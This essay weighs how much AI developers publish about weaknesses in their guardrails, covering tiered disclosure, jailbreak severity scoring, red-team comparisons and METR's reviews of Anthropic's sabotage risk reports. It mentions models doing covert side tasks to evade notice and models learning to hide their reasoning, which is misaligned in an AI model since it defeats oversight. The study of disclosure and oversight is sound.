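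The developer's own knowledge of a weakness matters nearly as much as the lack of a fix. An outsider who publishes a software flaw may be telling its maker about it for the first time, but a developer that describes a weakness in its own system card already knows about it and is best placed to repair it. Publication can still reach other people who might find a solution, and it can warn other developers. Anthropic said it disclosed the failures in its August risk report partly so that others would check for the same gaps, according to The Next Web. But it had already closed the contractor gap, so that warning did it little harm. A warning about an open weakness would reach attackers at the same time as other developers.

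The case for withholding details of a weakness is strong only when the weakness is hard to find, easy to use once described, already known to the developer and impossible to fix soon. If ordinary users run into a weakness every day, attackers will find it too, and omitting it from the system card mainly leaves the card's readers uninformed. The case for withholding a general admission that no guardrail stops every jailbreak is very weak, because every attacker already assumes it.

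Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and their main reason for caution about AI applies only imperfectly to guardrails. They focus mainly on misuse that exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which they argue are on average harder to patch than software. A developer can at least retrain a classifier on its own servers. They also consider only the effect on security, and accept that other benefits of publishing, including public accountability, may outweigh the harm even where it helps attackers more than defenders.

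### Concessions from people who want more documentation

Some of the best support for withholding details comes from researchers who want fuller documentation. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes a new section of the model card covering how attractive the model is to attackers, where its data came from, its defences and the results of security tests. The section would also state how many requests a user may send in a given time. For datasets, the paper proposes adding a list of known successful attacks. It concedes that attackers might use this information to design targeted attacks, so the new section could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. The concern is greatest for public and open-source models.

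The proposal acknowledges this danger but offers no solution. It suggests an experiment in which organisations document some of their systems in the new way, and researchers then attack those systems and others and compare the success rates. This would show whether writing the section makes developers more careful, but it would reveal little about the danger unless the attackers read the documents first.

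The problem is more serious for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, an organisation that works to protect children from sexual abuse, lists 15 open problems. One is how to use model cards for transparency "without inadvertently enabling offenders". Cards help well-meaning people choose models with good safeguards, but offenders can use the same information to choose models without them, so they don't need to bypass a guardrail.

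Kale and colleagues report that most material of this kind comes from open-source models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't add the missing safeguard to their copies, so this case is much like that of the master-key locks.

Withholding may not solve the problem, however. Kale and colleagues checked the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Nine had a model or system card, and only two of those, both for versions of OpenAI's Sora, reported tests concerning child sexual abuse material. They warn that missing documentation doesn't mean missing safeguards, and an offender who assumed it did would often be wrong. Still, if developers with strong protections describe them and the rest say nothing, silence starts to suggest that a developer's protections are weak. Kale and colleagues ask lawmakers to make developers disclose whether they filtered such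 material out of their training data. They also point out that a card protects children only if a developer can't release a model without the safeguards the card describes.

### What customers and researchers lose

The main objection to withholding details is that it keeps them from the people who most need them. A company that builds on someone else's model has to decide what protections to add, and it will probably choose badly if it doesn't know where the existing ones are weak. Researchers can't examine a safeguard that they know only by name. Kale and colleagues, though concerned about offenders, complain that developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of their safety mechanisms. They list the difficulty of assessing safeguards from outside as another open problem.

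Winters replies that developers should describe who oversees the system, how they review it and what they do after an incident, rather than how they engineered it. On this view, customers and regulators rarely need defensive thresholds or configuration details. That is right about thresholds, but many customers can't learn what they want to know from a description of process. For example, a bank may know that a committee approves every release but not whether the filter works in Portuguese.

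A developer can often publish what a weakness means for customers without explaining how to exploit it. For example, it can tell customers not to rely on a filter alone for a certain use and recommend a human check. Customers then know what to do, and attackers aren't given a method. This reduces the conflict between informing customers and withholding help from attackers, but doesn't remove it, because any warning precise enough for a customer to act on also gives an attacker a rough idea of where to look. The customer's need should usually take priority when the possible harm is modest, but a vaguer warning is easier to defend when the risk is a biological weapon.

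Developers can also withhold more than they need to. The August risk report left out one incident entirely. In its review, Claude judged the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and objected that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. Removing a whole passage is quicker than rewriting it, so a company in a hurry to publish will tend to cut too much.

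Shevlane and Dafoe note that some knowledge can circulate within the scientific community alone. Sharing details of safeguards this way would preserve some outside scrutiny, but someone would have to decide who belongs to that community, and the developer has an obvious interest in that decision.

A developer's own interest in secrecy is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Bostrom observes that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. A developer may want to hide a weakness because attackers could use it or because it is embarrassing, and readers of the published document can't tell which. One check is to ask whoever wants a sentence removed which guardrail would be weakened by publishing it, and how. If they can't answer, they are probably protecting the company's reputation.

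Bostrom also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, and that clumsy suppression often backfires. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, and made it a bestseller. A blacked-out paragraph in a risk report could similarly attract attackers by showing them that something valuable is there. A developer can avoid this by leaving the subject out altogether, but then honest readers won't know that anything is missing.

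## The case for reviewing each document and publishing in tiers

Most of a system card wouldn't help an attacker, but a few sentences might. People who take the middle position would therefore review each statement before release, publish nearly all of them, and share the few dangerous ones only with a smaller group of readers.

### Open design, closed exploit details

Sidhpurwala and colleagues state the middle position most plainly, as "open design and closed exploit details". They would publish a system's design, its evaluation methods, its governance and its hazards in general terms. Only trusted parties would get the prompts testers used in attacks, the thresholds at which filters trigger, and bypass instructions.

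They base this on the history of open-source software, where anyone could examine the code but people usually kept a flaw private until there was a fix. That history supports withholding exploit details as well as publishing designs.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate the card automatically whenever a developer builds the system. It could produce an internal version and a public one from the same records. Those records would include guardrail thresholds, so somebody has to mark them as internal or the public version will include them. A reviewer can make that decision once and the software will apply it to every later edition, but a person still has to read any free text.

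Their example is an invented health chatbot that users trick into giving dangerous advice. The company strengthens the guardrail, then publishes a new edition of the card that gives the hazard a number, names the general kind of bypass and describes the fix. The full incident report stays internal. Readers, including attackers, learn that earlier versions of the chatbot had the flaw, but only after the company has fixed it, though similar flaws may remain.

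### Who gets which details

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information into three tiers. The forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote the tiers for tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

| Tier | Who gets it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
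| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, safe example tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for getting the best performance out of a model |
| Private | The developer and others who guard against the risk, where they need the details | Specific vulnerabilities, details of training data, private datasets |

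The second tier may be compatible with Kohnfelder and Shostack's view that companies should publish their threat models, although the two appear to conflict. The documents share a name but probably differ in content. A threat model for an infusion pump mostly describes how the maker protects the device, whereas a full biological threat model may describe a route to a weapon.

Other proposals define the tiers by audience. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal industry department, also has three levels: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers or owners, who may need full details of every vulnerability. Winters adds a level for customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. This matters a good deal to companies that build on other firms' models, because it lets a bank, for example, learn whether a filter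 works in Portuguese without the developer making the answer public.

A restricted tier becomes less safe as more people are added to it. As Kerckhoffs argued about cipher machines, a fact that hundreds of people need to know will probably get out. A developer that sends the same detailed report to 500 customers should expect attackers to read it eventually. Details that would do serious harm if they leaked should go only to a handful of named people.

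The forum and ISED also start from different defaults. The forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so creates no hazard. ISED would maximise transparency and withhold information only by deliberate choice. The default determines what happens whenever reviewers are unsure, which will be often. The forum's default suits biology, where one mistake could be irreversible, and ISED's suits a shopping assistant.

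Letting the tier depend on the results, as the forum does for several items, creates a problem. If a model has a dangerous capability, the forum accepts that its developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. But if a developer names the branch of biology it tested only when the results are reassuring, attackers can learn something from the omission, while honest readers get the most detail about the least worrying models. A developer can avoid some of this by deciding what it will report in general terms before it sees the results.

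### How STREAM treats hazardous detail

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. It has a fixed list of 28 criteria, and a report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each. The team consulted 23 experts and changed or removed criteria that reviewers thought might expose sensitive information.

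A developer can still leave out a hazardous detail without losing points, as long as it confirms in the report that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about it. Readers can then tell which omitted details someone outside the company has seen.

STREAM also shows how to redact a passage without making it useless. It asks for at least one sample question and answer from each test. In its model example, labels replace the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps. One label records that four steps, about 600 words in total, are missing. The example also gives the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. Honest readers can judge how demanding the test was, and they learn much more than they would from an unlabelled black box, but an attacker gets no protocol.

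McCaslin and colleagues count detailed information as hazardous if, for example, it covers how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to complete critical parts of an attack, or little-known facts about pathogens. Their exemption also covers proprietary methods, so a developer could use it to protect a commercial secret, although the independent party would still have to see that secret.

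The standard is less useful for reviewing a description of a guardrail. It covers tests of what a model can do, and it measures only how well a report describes them. A report could get full marks while describing a poor test or a dangerous model.

### Flaws with a fix and flaws without one

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that is more useful for weaknesses in guardrails. The policy, last updated in August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws.

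Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that nearly everyone agrees is undesirable, that could soon lead to harm by giving malicious people meaningful help, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Most are ordinary software flaws, but the class also includes a small minority of guardrail weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem.

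Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, damage to users' mental health and most other problems with how a model behaves. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Secrecy often doesn't help. For example, a chatbot that manipulates lonely users does harm without any attacker, and people who know about it can choose another product.

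A universal jailbreak that nobody can fix doesn't fit neatly into either class. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a vulnerability requires a feasible fix. Its exception for information hazards probably covers this case, because it lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the system. Transluce could then announce that the weakness exists and keep the method private.

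A developer reviewing its own system card can likewise ask whether it can fix a flaw soon and who would be harmed by its silence in the meantime. It can also copy another of Transluce's practices by keeping some attack examples private even after disclosure. If a fix stops the published examples but not the private ones, it hasn't removed the underlying weakness.

Any delay needs an end date, or it can easily become permanent. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may share a vulnerability more widely once they have patched it or after a preset period, such as 12 months. Twelve months is about six times Transluce's limit. Biological risk may justify some of the difference, but the forum represents developers and Transluce tests their products, so one would expect the forum to propose a longer deadline.

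### Reviewing a draft step by step

ISED advises evaluators to analyse what people could infer from information about jailbreak tests before they share it. Winters wants companies to ask the same about all their AI documentation. Neither explains how to do this analysis. The procedure below combines their question with estimates of discoverability and the attacker's gain. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure as a whole.

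1. List the factual statements in the document.
2. Name the hostile readers who are likely to use it.
3. Ask what each of them could infer from a statement, alone or combined with earlier publications.
4. Estimate how easily they could discover the same thing without the document.
5. Score the attacker's gain.
6. Weigh that gain against what honest readers would lose.
7. Publish the statement, make it more general, delay it until there is a fix, move it to a restricted tier or redact it.
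8. Give the draft to one of two matched red teams (people hired to attack the system) and compare their results.

The first step is to list each fact separately, since one sentence can contain several. A reader of "We tested the filter in nine languages and it blocked 96% of harmful requests" learns that there is a filter, how many languages the testers covered and how often it failed. The list also includes facts in captions, change logs and file names. Most statements in a 200-page card need only a glance, so the reviewer can spend the time on those most likely to help an attacker, such as statements about failure modes and test coverage.

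The hostile readers need a more specific description than "hackers". A bank might list a customer who wants one undeserved refund, an organised fraud gang, and someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot to post online. They differ in skill and patience, so a sentence that is useless to the gang may help the customer.

Reviewers will most easily miss what documents reveal in combination. A company's help page may list the 12 languages its assistant speaks, while its system card lists the nine in which it was safe to rely on the test results. Anyone who compares the lists can work out which three languages lack reliable test results. Suppliers' documents matter too, because a card that names the underlying model lets readers look up everything its developer has published about it. Deletions can also be informative. If last year's card described a monitoring system and this year's doesn't,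 a reader may wonder whether the company has switched it off.

The easiest way to estimate discoverability is to ask somebody who doesn't know the fact to spend an hour looking for it with an ordinary account and a search engine. If they find it with their first question, publishing it will add very little. If they make no progress, the reviewer learns only that the fact isn't obvious, since a determined attacker may spend weeks looking. This test is still better than asking the engineers who built the system, who will probably overestimate how obvious the fact is.

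### What publication changes on Anthropic's severity scale

The four axes of Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks help with the fifth step. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from Anthropic's definitions.

| Axis | What it measures | Effect of publishing the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | None at first |
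| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | None |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill someone who has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack | None, unless the document includes examples or code |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Rises to the maximum |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If a jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, scoring stops and the level is 0. Staff can raise a level that seems too low, but they can't lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

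Publication mainly changes a technique's discoverability, because the other axes describe what the technique does once somebody has it. Anthropic gives the full discoverability score to a technique that is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work to find. The harm from publishing therefore depends on how much publication raises the score, which is very little if anyone could already find the technique in ten minutes.

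A given rise in discoverability matters more when the other scores are high. Moving a jailbreak from level 3 to level 4 adds much more danger than moving one from level 1 to level 2, because the scale is exponential. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on statements that would lead an attacker to something both serious and hard to find.

One of Anthropic's scoring rules could mislead a reviewer because it allows a technique to score zero for discoverability when a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Somebody else could still find the technique independently, so a reviewer should consider who could work it out as well as who already knows it.

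Scores also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been scored as severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A company that restricts or redacts a passage should review it later, since it may have become harmless.

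The scale measures complete techniques, but a sentence in a system card usually gives only a hint. A hint raises a weakness's discoverability part of the way, and a reviewer has to guess how far. The attacker's gain from the sentence depends on that increase and on how much damage somebody could do with the weakness.

The names of the axes may soon change. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a shared framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and the forum is taking comments until December 21. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. The factors are close enough to Anthropic's that the same reasoning about publication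 should apply.

### Choosing what to do with a statement

It is easier to judge what honest readers lose when a detail is withheld if the reviewer names a specific reader and a decision the detail could affect. A hospital might choose a different product if it knew that a filter had not been tested on medical questions, so hiding that fact is a real loss to the hospital. A customer is unlikely to decide differently on learning that a filter fires at 0.82 rather than 0.79. If the reviewer can't tell whether a detail would matter, they can ask a customer.

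Some information should stay in the public version whatever the reviewer decides about the details. ISED lists the minimum that anyone reporting a test should include: what the test was for, how it worked, which model and settings it covered, how far readers can rely on the results, and any conflicts of interest. A report that leaves these out may be safe from attackers, but only because it gives all readers very little information.

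Before choosing among the five options, the company should ask whether it can fix the weakness before the release date. If it can, there may be nothing left to hide. If it can't, the choice depends on who needs the information.

- Publish the statement as it stands if it gives attackers little or if honest readers badly need it.
- Generalise it if readers need the fact but not the detail. ISED suggests describing how a hazardous dataset was made and checked, perhaps with artificial examples, without releasing its contents.
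- Delay it if a fix is on the way. Set the date now, and decide what will happen if the fix is late.
- Move it to a restricted tier if particular people need the detail, such as customers who have to add their own protection.
- Redact it if nobody outside the company needs it, or if even a restricted group is too large. A label should tell readers what kind of information is missing.

Someone then has to read the whole document again, because replacing an exact figure with a general description on page 12 doesn't keep it private if a table on page 90 still contains it.

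### A bank's refund assistant

An invented example shows how the scoring works. A bank plans to publish a document about the AI assistant that handles its refund requests. The reviewers pick out three statements and assume 40 fraud attempts a year. They estimate the cost of publishing each statement by multiplying the attempts per year by the rise in the success rate and the loss from each success.

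| Statement | Rise in success rate | Loss per success | Extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can approve refunds of up to £200 | 1 percentage point | £200 | £80 |
| The bank has not tested its fraud checks in four named languages | 15 points, from 5% to 20% | £5,000 | £30,000 |
| The assistant refused 97% of fraudulent requests in tests | None | Not needed | £0 |

A fraudster can easily discover the refund limit by asking for different amounts and seeing when the assistant passes the request to a member of staff. Reading the limit in a document saves a few messages and may help the fraudster make a false claim just below it. The estimated loss is 40 × 0.01 × £200, or £80 a year. Honest customers benefit from knowing when they will deal with a person, so the bank should publish the limit.

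By contrast, publishing the names of the languages in which the fraud checks are untested would cost an estimated £30,000 a year. The reviewers think that someone who defeats the checks could claim about 25 refunds at the limit, or £5,000, before staff notice. They also think that an attacker who knows where the checks are untested would succeed 20% of the time instead of 5%. With 40 attempts a year, the added loss would be 40 × 0.15 × £5,000.

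An attacker can't learn from the overall refusal rate which requests get through. A failure rate can sometimes encourage people to keep trying, but this bank locks an account after a few refused requests, so persistence doesn't help much. Customers and regulators learn something from the figure, so the bank can publish it.

Even with £30,000 at stake, deleting the names of the languages would be a mistake, because it would protect the bank only from attackers who don't discover the gap themselves. Any of them can try another language by sending one message. The bank would lose 40 × 0.05 × £5,000, or £10,000 a year, to this kind of fraud if none of them did, and £40,000 if all of them did, even if it published nothing.

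The truth is probably somewhere in between. If half the attackers discovered the gap unaided, the bank would lose £25,000 a year without publishing anything, and publication would add only £15,000. When a weakness is easier to discover, the bank loses more by staying silent and publication adds less to the loss, and both are reasons to fix the weakness.

In this case, the bank can fix the problem by testing the checks in the four languages and repairing whatever fails. Until then, it can send conversations in those languages to staff, which it could probably arrange within days. If the repair works, the success rate falls back to 5% regardless of what attackers have read, and the document can list the languages as tested. Customers who write in those languages also get an assistant that works properly, which they wouldn't get if the bank only deleted a sentence from the document.

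If the bank couldn't fix the gap soon, it would have a harder choice. It could say publicly that its testing doesn't yet cover every language, and name the untested languages only to its regulator and business partners. But it would have to remove any public list of the languages it has tested, or readers could work out which ones it hasn't.

### How far the guesses drive the result

These figures are all estimates, and small changes in them make a large difference. If each of the three numbers behind the £30,000 could be half or double what the reviewers think, the cost could be anything from £3,750 to £240,000 a year. A reviewer who wants to publish could guess, without being obviously wrong, that knowing the languages raises success only to 6%, which gives £2,000. A colleague who wants to withhold could just as plausibly guess 50%, which gives £90,000.

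The ranking of the statements is much more reliable than the amounts. The bank knows that a single refund can't exceed £200. If the other two numbers could each be half or double their estimates, publishing the limit would cost between £20 and £320 a year. Even £320 is far below the lowest estimate for the languages. The estimates are precise enough to show which statement needs work first, but not whether a £50,000 repair would pay for itself.

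Two of the assumptions are especially questionable. The bank probably took its 40 attempts from its own records, which leave out fraud that nobody noticed. The calculation also assumes that publication doesn't attract more attackers. If naming the languages doubled the attempts to 80, the yearly loss would rise from £10,000 to £80,000, so publication would cost £70,000 rather than £30,000.

Reviewers can guess more honestly by each writing down their guesses and reasons separately before discussing them. Large disagreements show where the bank needs better information. Reviewers should also keep the figures and compare them with what happens after publication, since otherwise they won't learn whether they tend to guess too high or too low.

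This sort of calculation suits fraud, where losses are modest and attempts are frequent. It works poorly for a guardrail against biological weapons, because the reviewer would be multiplying a tiny, unknown probability by an enormous harm that nobody can price, and could get almost any answer. In such a case, a cautious default like the Frontier Model Forum's is easier to defend than a figure in pounds.

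### Testing the draft on two red teams

The last step replaces some of the guesses with evidence. The company recruits testers and divides them at random into two teams of similar skill. Both teams get the same system, goals, time and number of requests. Both can use anything already public, including earlier editions of the document, but only one team gets the draft.

If the team with the draft succeeds more often or sooner, the difference estimates how much the draft would help an attacker. The other team's results show what attackers can discover without it. This design keeps the system the same and changes only what the testers read, whereas *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* suggests comparing documented systems with undocumented ones.

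The test can detect large effects but not small ones. Each team needs roughly 75 independent attempts for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 8,000 attempts per team. Attempts by the same tester aren't independent, because a tester who finds a way in can reuse it. A bank that can afford ten testers will see a difference only if the draft helps a great deal.

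Testers should log why they tried each approach. If three people on one team went straight to an untested language after reading the same sentence, and nobody on the other team thought of it, that suggests the sentence led them there, which is important to know even though the numbers are small. A result with no successful attempts deserves less confidence, because a team that fails in all 40 of its attempts could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

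The choice of testers also affects the result. Top specialists may find every weakness without the draft, and complete beginners may be unable to use it, so either group could make the draft look harmless. The best testers fall between the two, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". They have to keep the draft confidential, and nobody who has read it can join the comparison team next time.

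Testing every edition of every document with two teams costs too much. A small company might run the test once, on its most revealing draft, and use the results to correct its later estimates. For a routine update, it could ask one outsider to attack the system for an afternoon using the new text. Without a comparison team, it wouldn't know how much the text had helped, but it might still find a weakness to fix before publication.

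## The case for letting outsiders check what is withheld

A company that publishes in tiers still decides what the public can't read. It may cut a sentence because it would help an attacker, embarrass the company or interest a competitor, and these reasons often overlap. For instance, details of how the company filters its training data might help someone plant corrupt material, and they are also worth money to a competitor.

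People who take the fourth position accept that some details must stay private, but they want an outsider to read the full version and report publicly on whether the cuts were reasonable. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, has done this with Anthropic's documents since 2025. Its reviews show what an outsider can find out and how much that depends on the terms of access.

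### Fraud detection in British government records

Governments face the same problem with the algorithms they use on their citizens. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record covers what the tool does, why the department uses it, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Departments can leave out details, and occasionally the whole record, on grounds much like the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. One ground is that disclosure would harm the prevention or detection of crime, so a department can withhold much of the detail about a fraud-detection system. Officials usually call the danger "gaming", meaning that people who know what the system looks for will change their claims to avoid being flagged.

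The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, used this argument about a machine-learning system that looks for fraud in applications for advance payments of Universal Credit. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis of the system, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The rate at which the system wrongly picked people out varied by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department would not reveal which groups fared worse, and officials said this was to stop fraudsters gaming the system.

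This is a weak reason for withholding the information from honest claimants, because nobody can change their age to avoid an investigation. It is a better reason for withholding it from organised fraudsters, since a gang using stolen identities could choose the kind of person the system is less likely to flag. But the department also has an obvious interest in not naming the groups it treats worse, and outsiders cannot tell whether that interest or the risk of fraud decided the matter.

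Under British freedom of information law, someone whose request a department refuses can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can read the withheld material and order its release. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. A department that withholds material on crime-prevention grounds must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Apart from some statutory rules on redaction, no comparable check applies when an AI company cuts material from its own system card, so outsiders can usually review the cuts only if the company agrees.

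### METR's four criteria

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the AI itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report and the redacted version and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR assessed them on four criteria:

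- Scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company published.
- Balance: whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the cuts bear on the reviewer's own disagreements with the report.

A redaction can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a company might honestly label redacted text as a trade secret, even though that text is the only evidence for its main claim.

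Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that all the cuts fitted the stated reasons and found them justified on balance. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers would have had to wonder whether Anthropic had also altered the surrounding text.

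Only two sets of redacted details were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them but asked it to summarise what was missing. The final version therefore states that Anthropic shared this evidence, so readers can tell what sort of evidence METR relied on without seeing the details.

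METR made its most useful discovery by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which had little to do with redactions. One assumption concerned training pressure on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing it. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A member of the public could have spotted the vague claim but had no way to make anyone look into it.

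METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed only one such employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview gives some protection against honest mistakes but very little against a company that set out to mislead.

### Five redactions and a better label

By March 2026, each redaction had its own label. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, counts five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property protection. METR accepted those labels but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no actual intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", though METR would have preferred "public safety and operational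 security reasons".

Withholding a passage for public safety suggests that it could help somebody hurt other people, while withholding it for operational security usually means protecting an organisation's own defences and working methods. A company that labels both as public safety makes its redactions look more public-spirited than they are, and readers who notice will trust the label less next time. The company can use the more exact label without revealing anything to an attacker.

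Anthropic also cited misuse and commercial sensitivity, the same general grounds it gave in 2025. METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed the company without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, except that it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

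The answers to METR's questions seem to have mattered more. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and some replies contained information in neither version of the report. For example, Anthropic had published the results of a test in which Opus 4.6 tried to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published these answers, since they weren't redactions.

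### A section with nothing blacked out

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows why counting redactions is a poor way to measure what is missing. In the section under review, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR had no redactions to comment on, so by that count the section was more open than either of the earlier reports.

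But the argument relied substantially on evidence that was never in the document, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic did not have to give a reason for leaving this material out, because it hadn't redacted anything. METR saw some of the material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

The survey was the main evidence. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, which was roughly whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR was able to see the questions. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero. Anthropic followed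 up with five people who had at first given a higher answer. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's summary counted that person with the others. METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how the company had presented its evidence.

No reader could have found that error in the published text. If the passage had been blacked out, readers would at least have known there was something to ask about, but the one-sentence summary gave no hint of that. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

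The rest of that Risk Report did have redactions. Anthropic removed one appendix entirely, including its title in the table of contents.

An outside reviewer should start from the document's main claims instead of its redactions. For each claim, the reviewer can list the evidence and note whether it is public, redacted or missing from the document. Missing evidence is easy to overlook, and METR's four criteria don't cover it because all four concern redactions.

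### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets rules for redactions and outside reviews. Under section 3.5 of version 3.4, in force from July 8, the company aims to minimise redactions. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to briefly explain why it was made, but warns that these explanations will often be very general.

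The policy lists four grounds for withholding information: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Embarrassment isn't one of them, but the list is explicitly incomplete, and the second ground extends to "other confidential business information", which could cover much that a company would rather not discuss.

Under Section 3.6, outside reviewers receive the whole report except anything Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and they judge the public redactions on the same four criteria that METR used. Anthropic has to commission this review only if the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with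 the conclusions.

This second test checks for the right thing but applies only to redactions. The section that METR reviewed in May would pass easily, although its readers lacked much of the evidence. The people who decide whether a report is significantly redacted are also insiders: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company. As a safeguard, Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object. They know far more than any outside reviewer would, but they are not independent, because the company pays them.

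The rules on who can be a reviewer are stricter. Neither the organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The reviewer's income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and it can request a review even when the two conditions aren't met. Reviewers may publish any criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

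### The August report and Claude's objection

The first Risk Report under these rules came out in August 2026 without an outside review, because the Trust had not asked for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomes the number of embarrassing failures that Anthropic chose to disclose, but only on the assumption that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Someone with access to the full version could have checked that assumption, and thezvi thinks the Trust should request a review next time.

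The only published review was Claude's, which objected to the complete redaction of one incident. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic wrote that two of Claude's criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but the redaction was not one of them. The Next Web does not report why Anthropic withheld the incident.

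A company's own product is an odd choice of independent reviewer. Claude's review opened with the disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and Anthropic had both trained the reviewer and decided what it could see. But a model can search far more internal material in 24 minutes than a person could, and this review produced a specific complaint that Anthropic then published. The natural next step would be to show the incident to a human reviewer who doesn't work for Anthropic.

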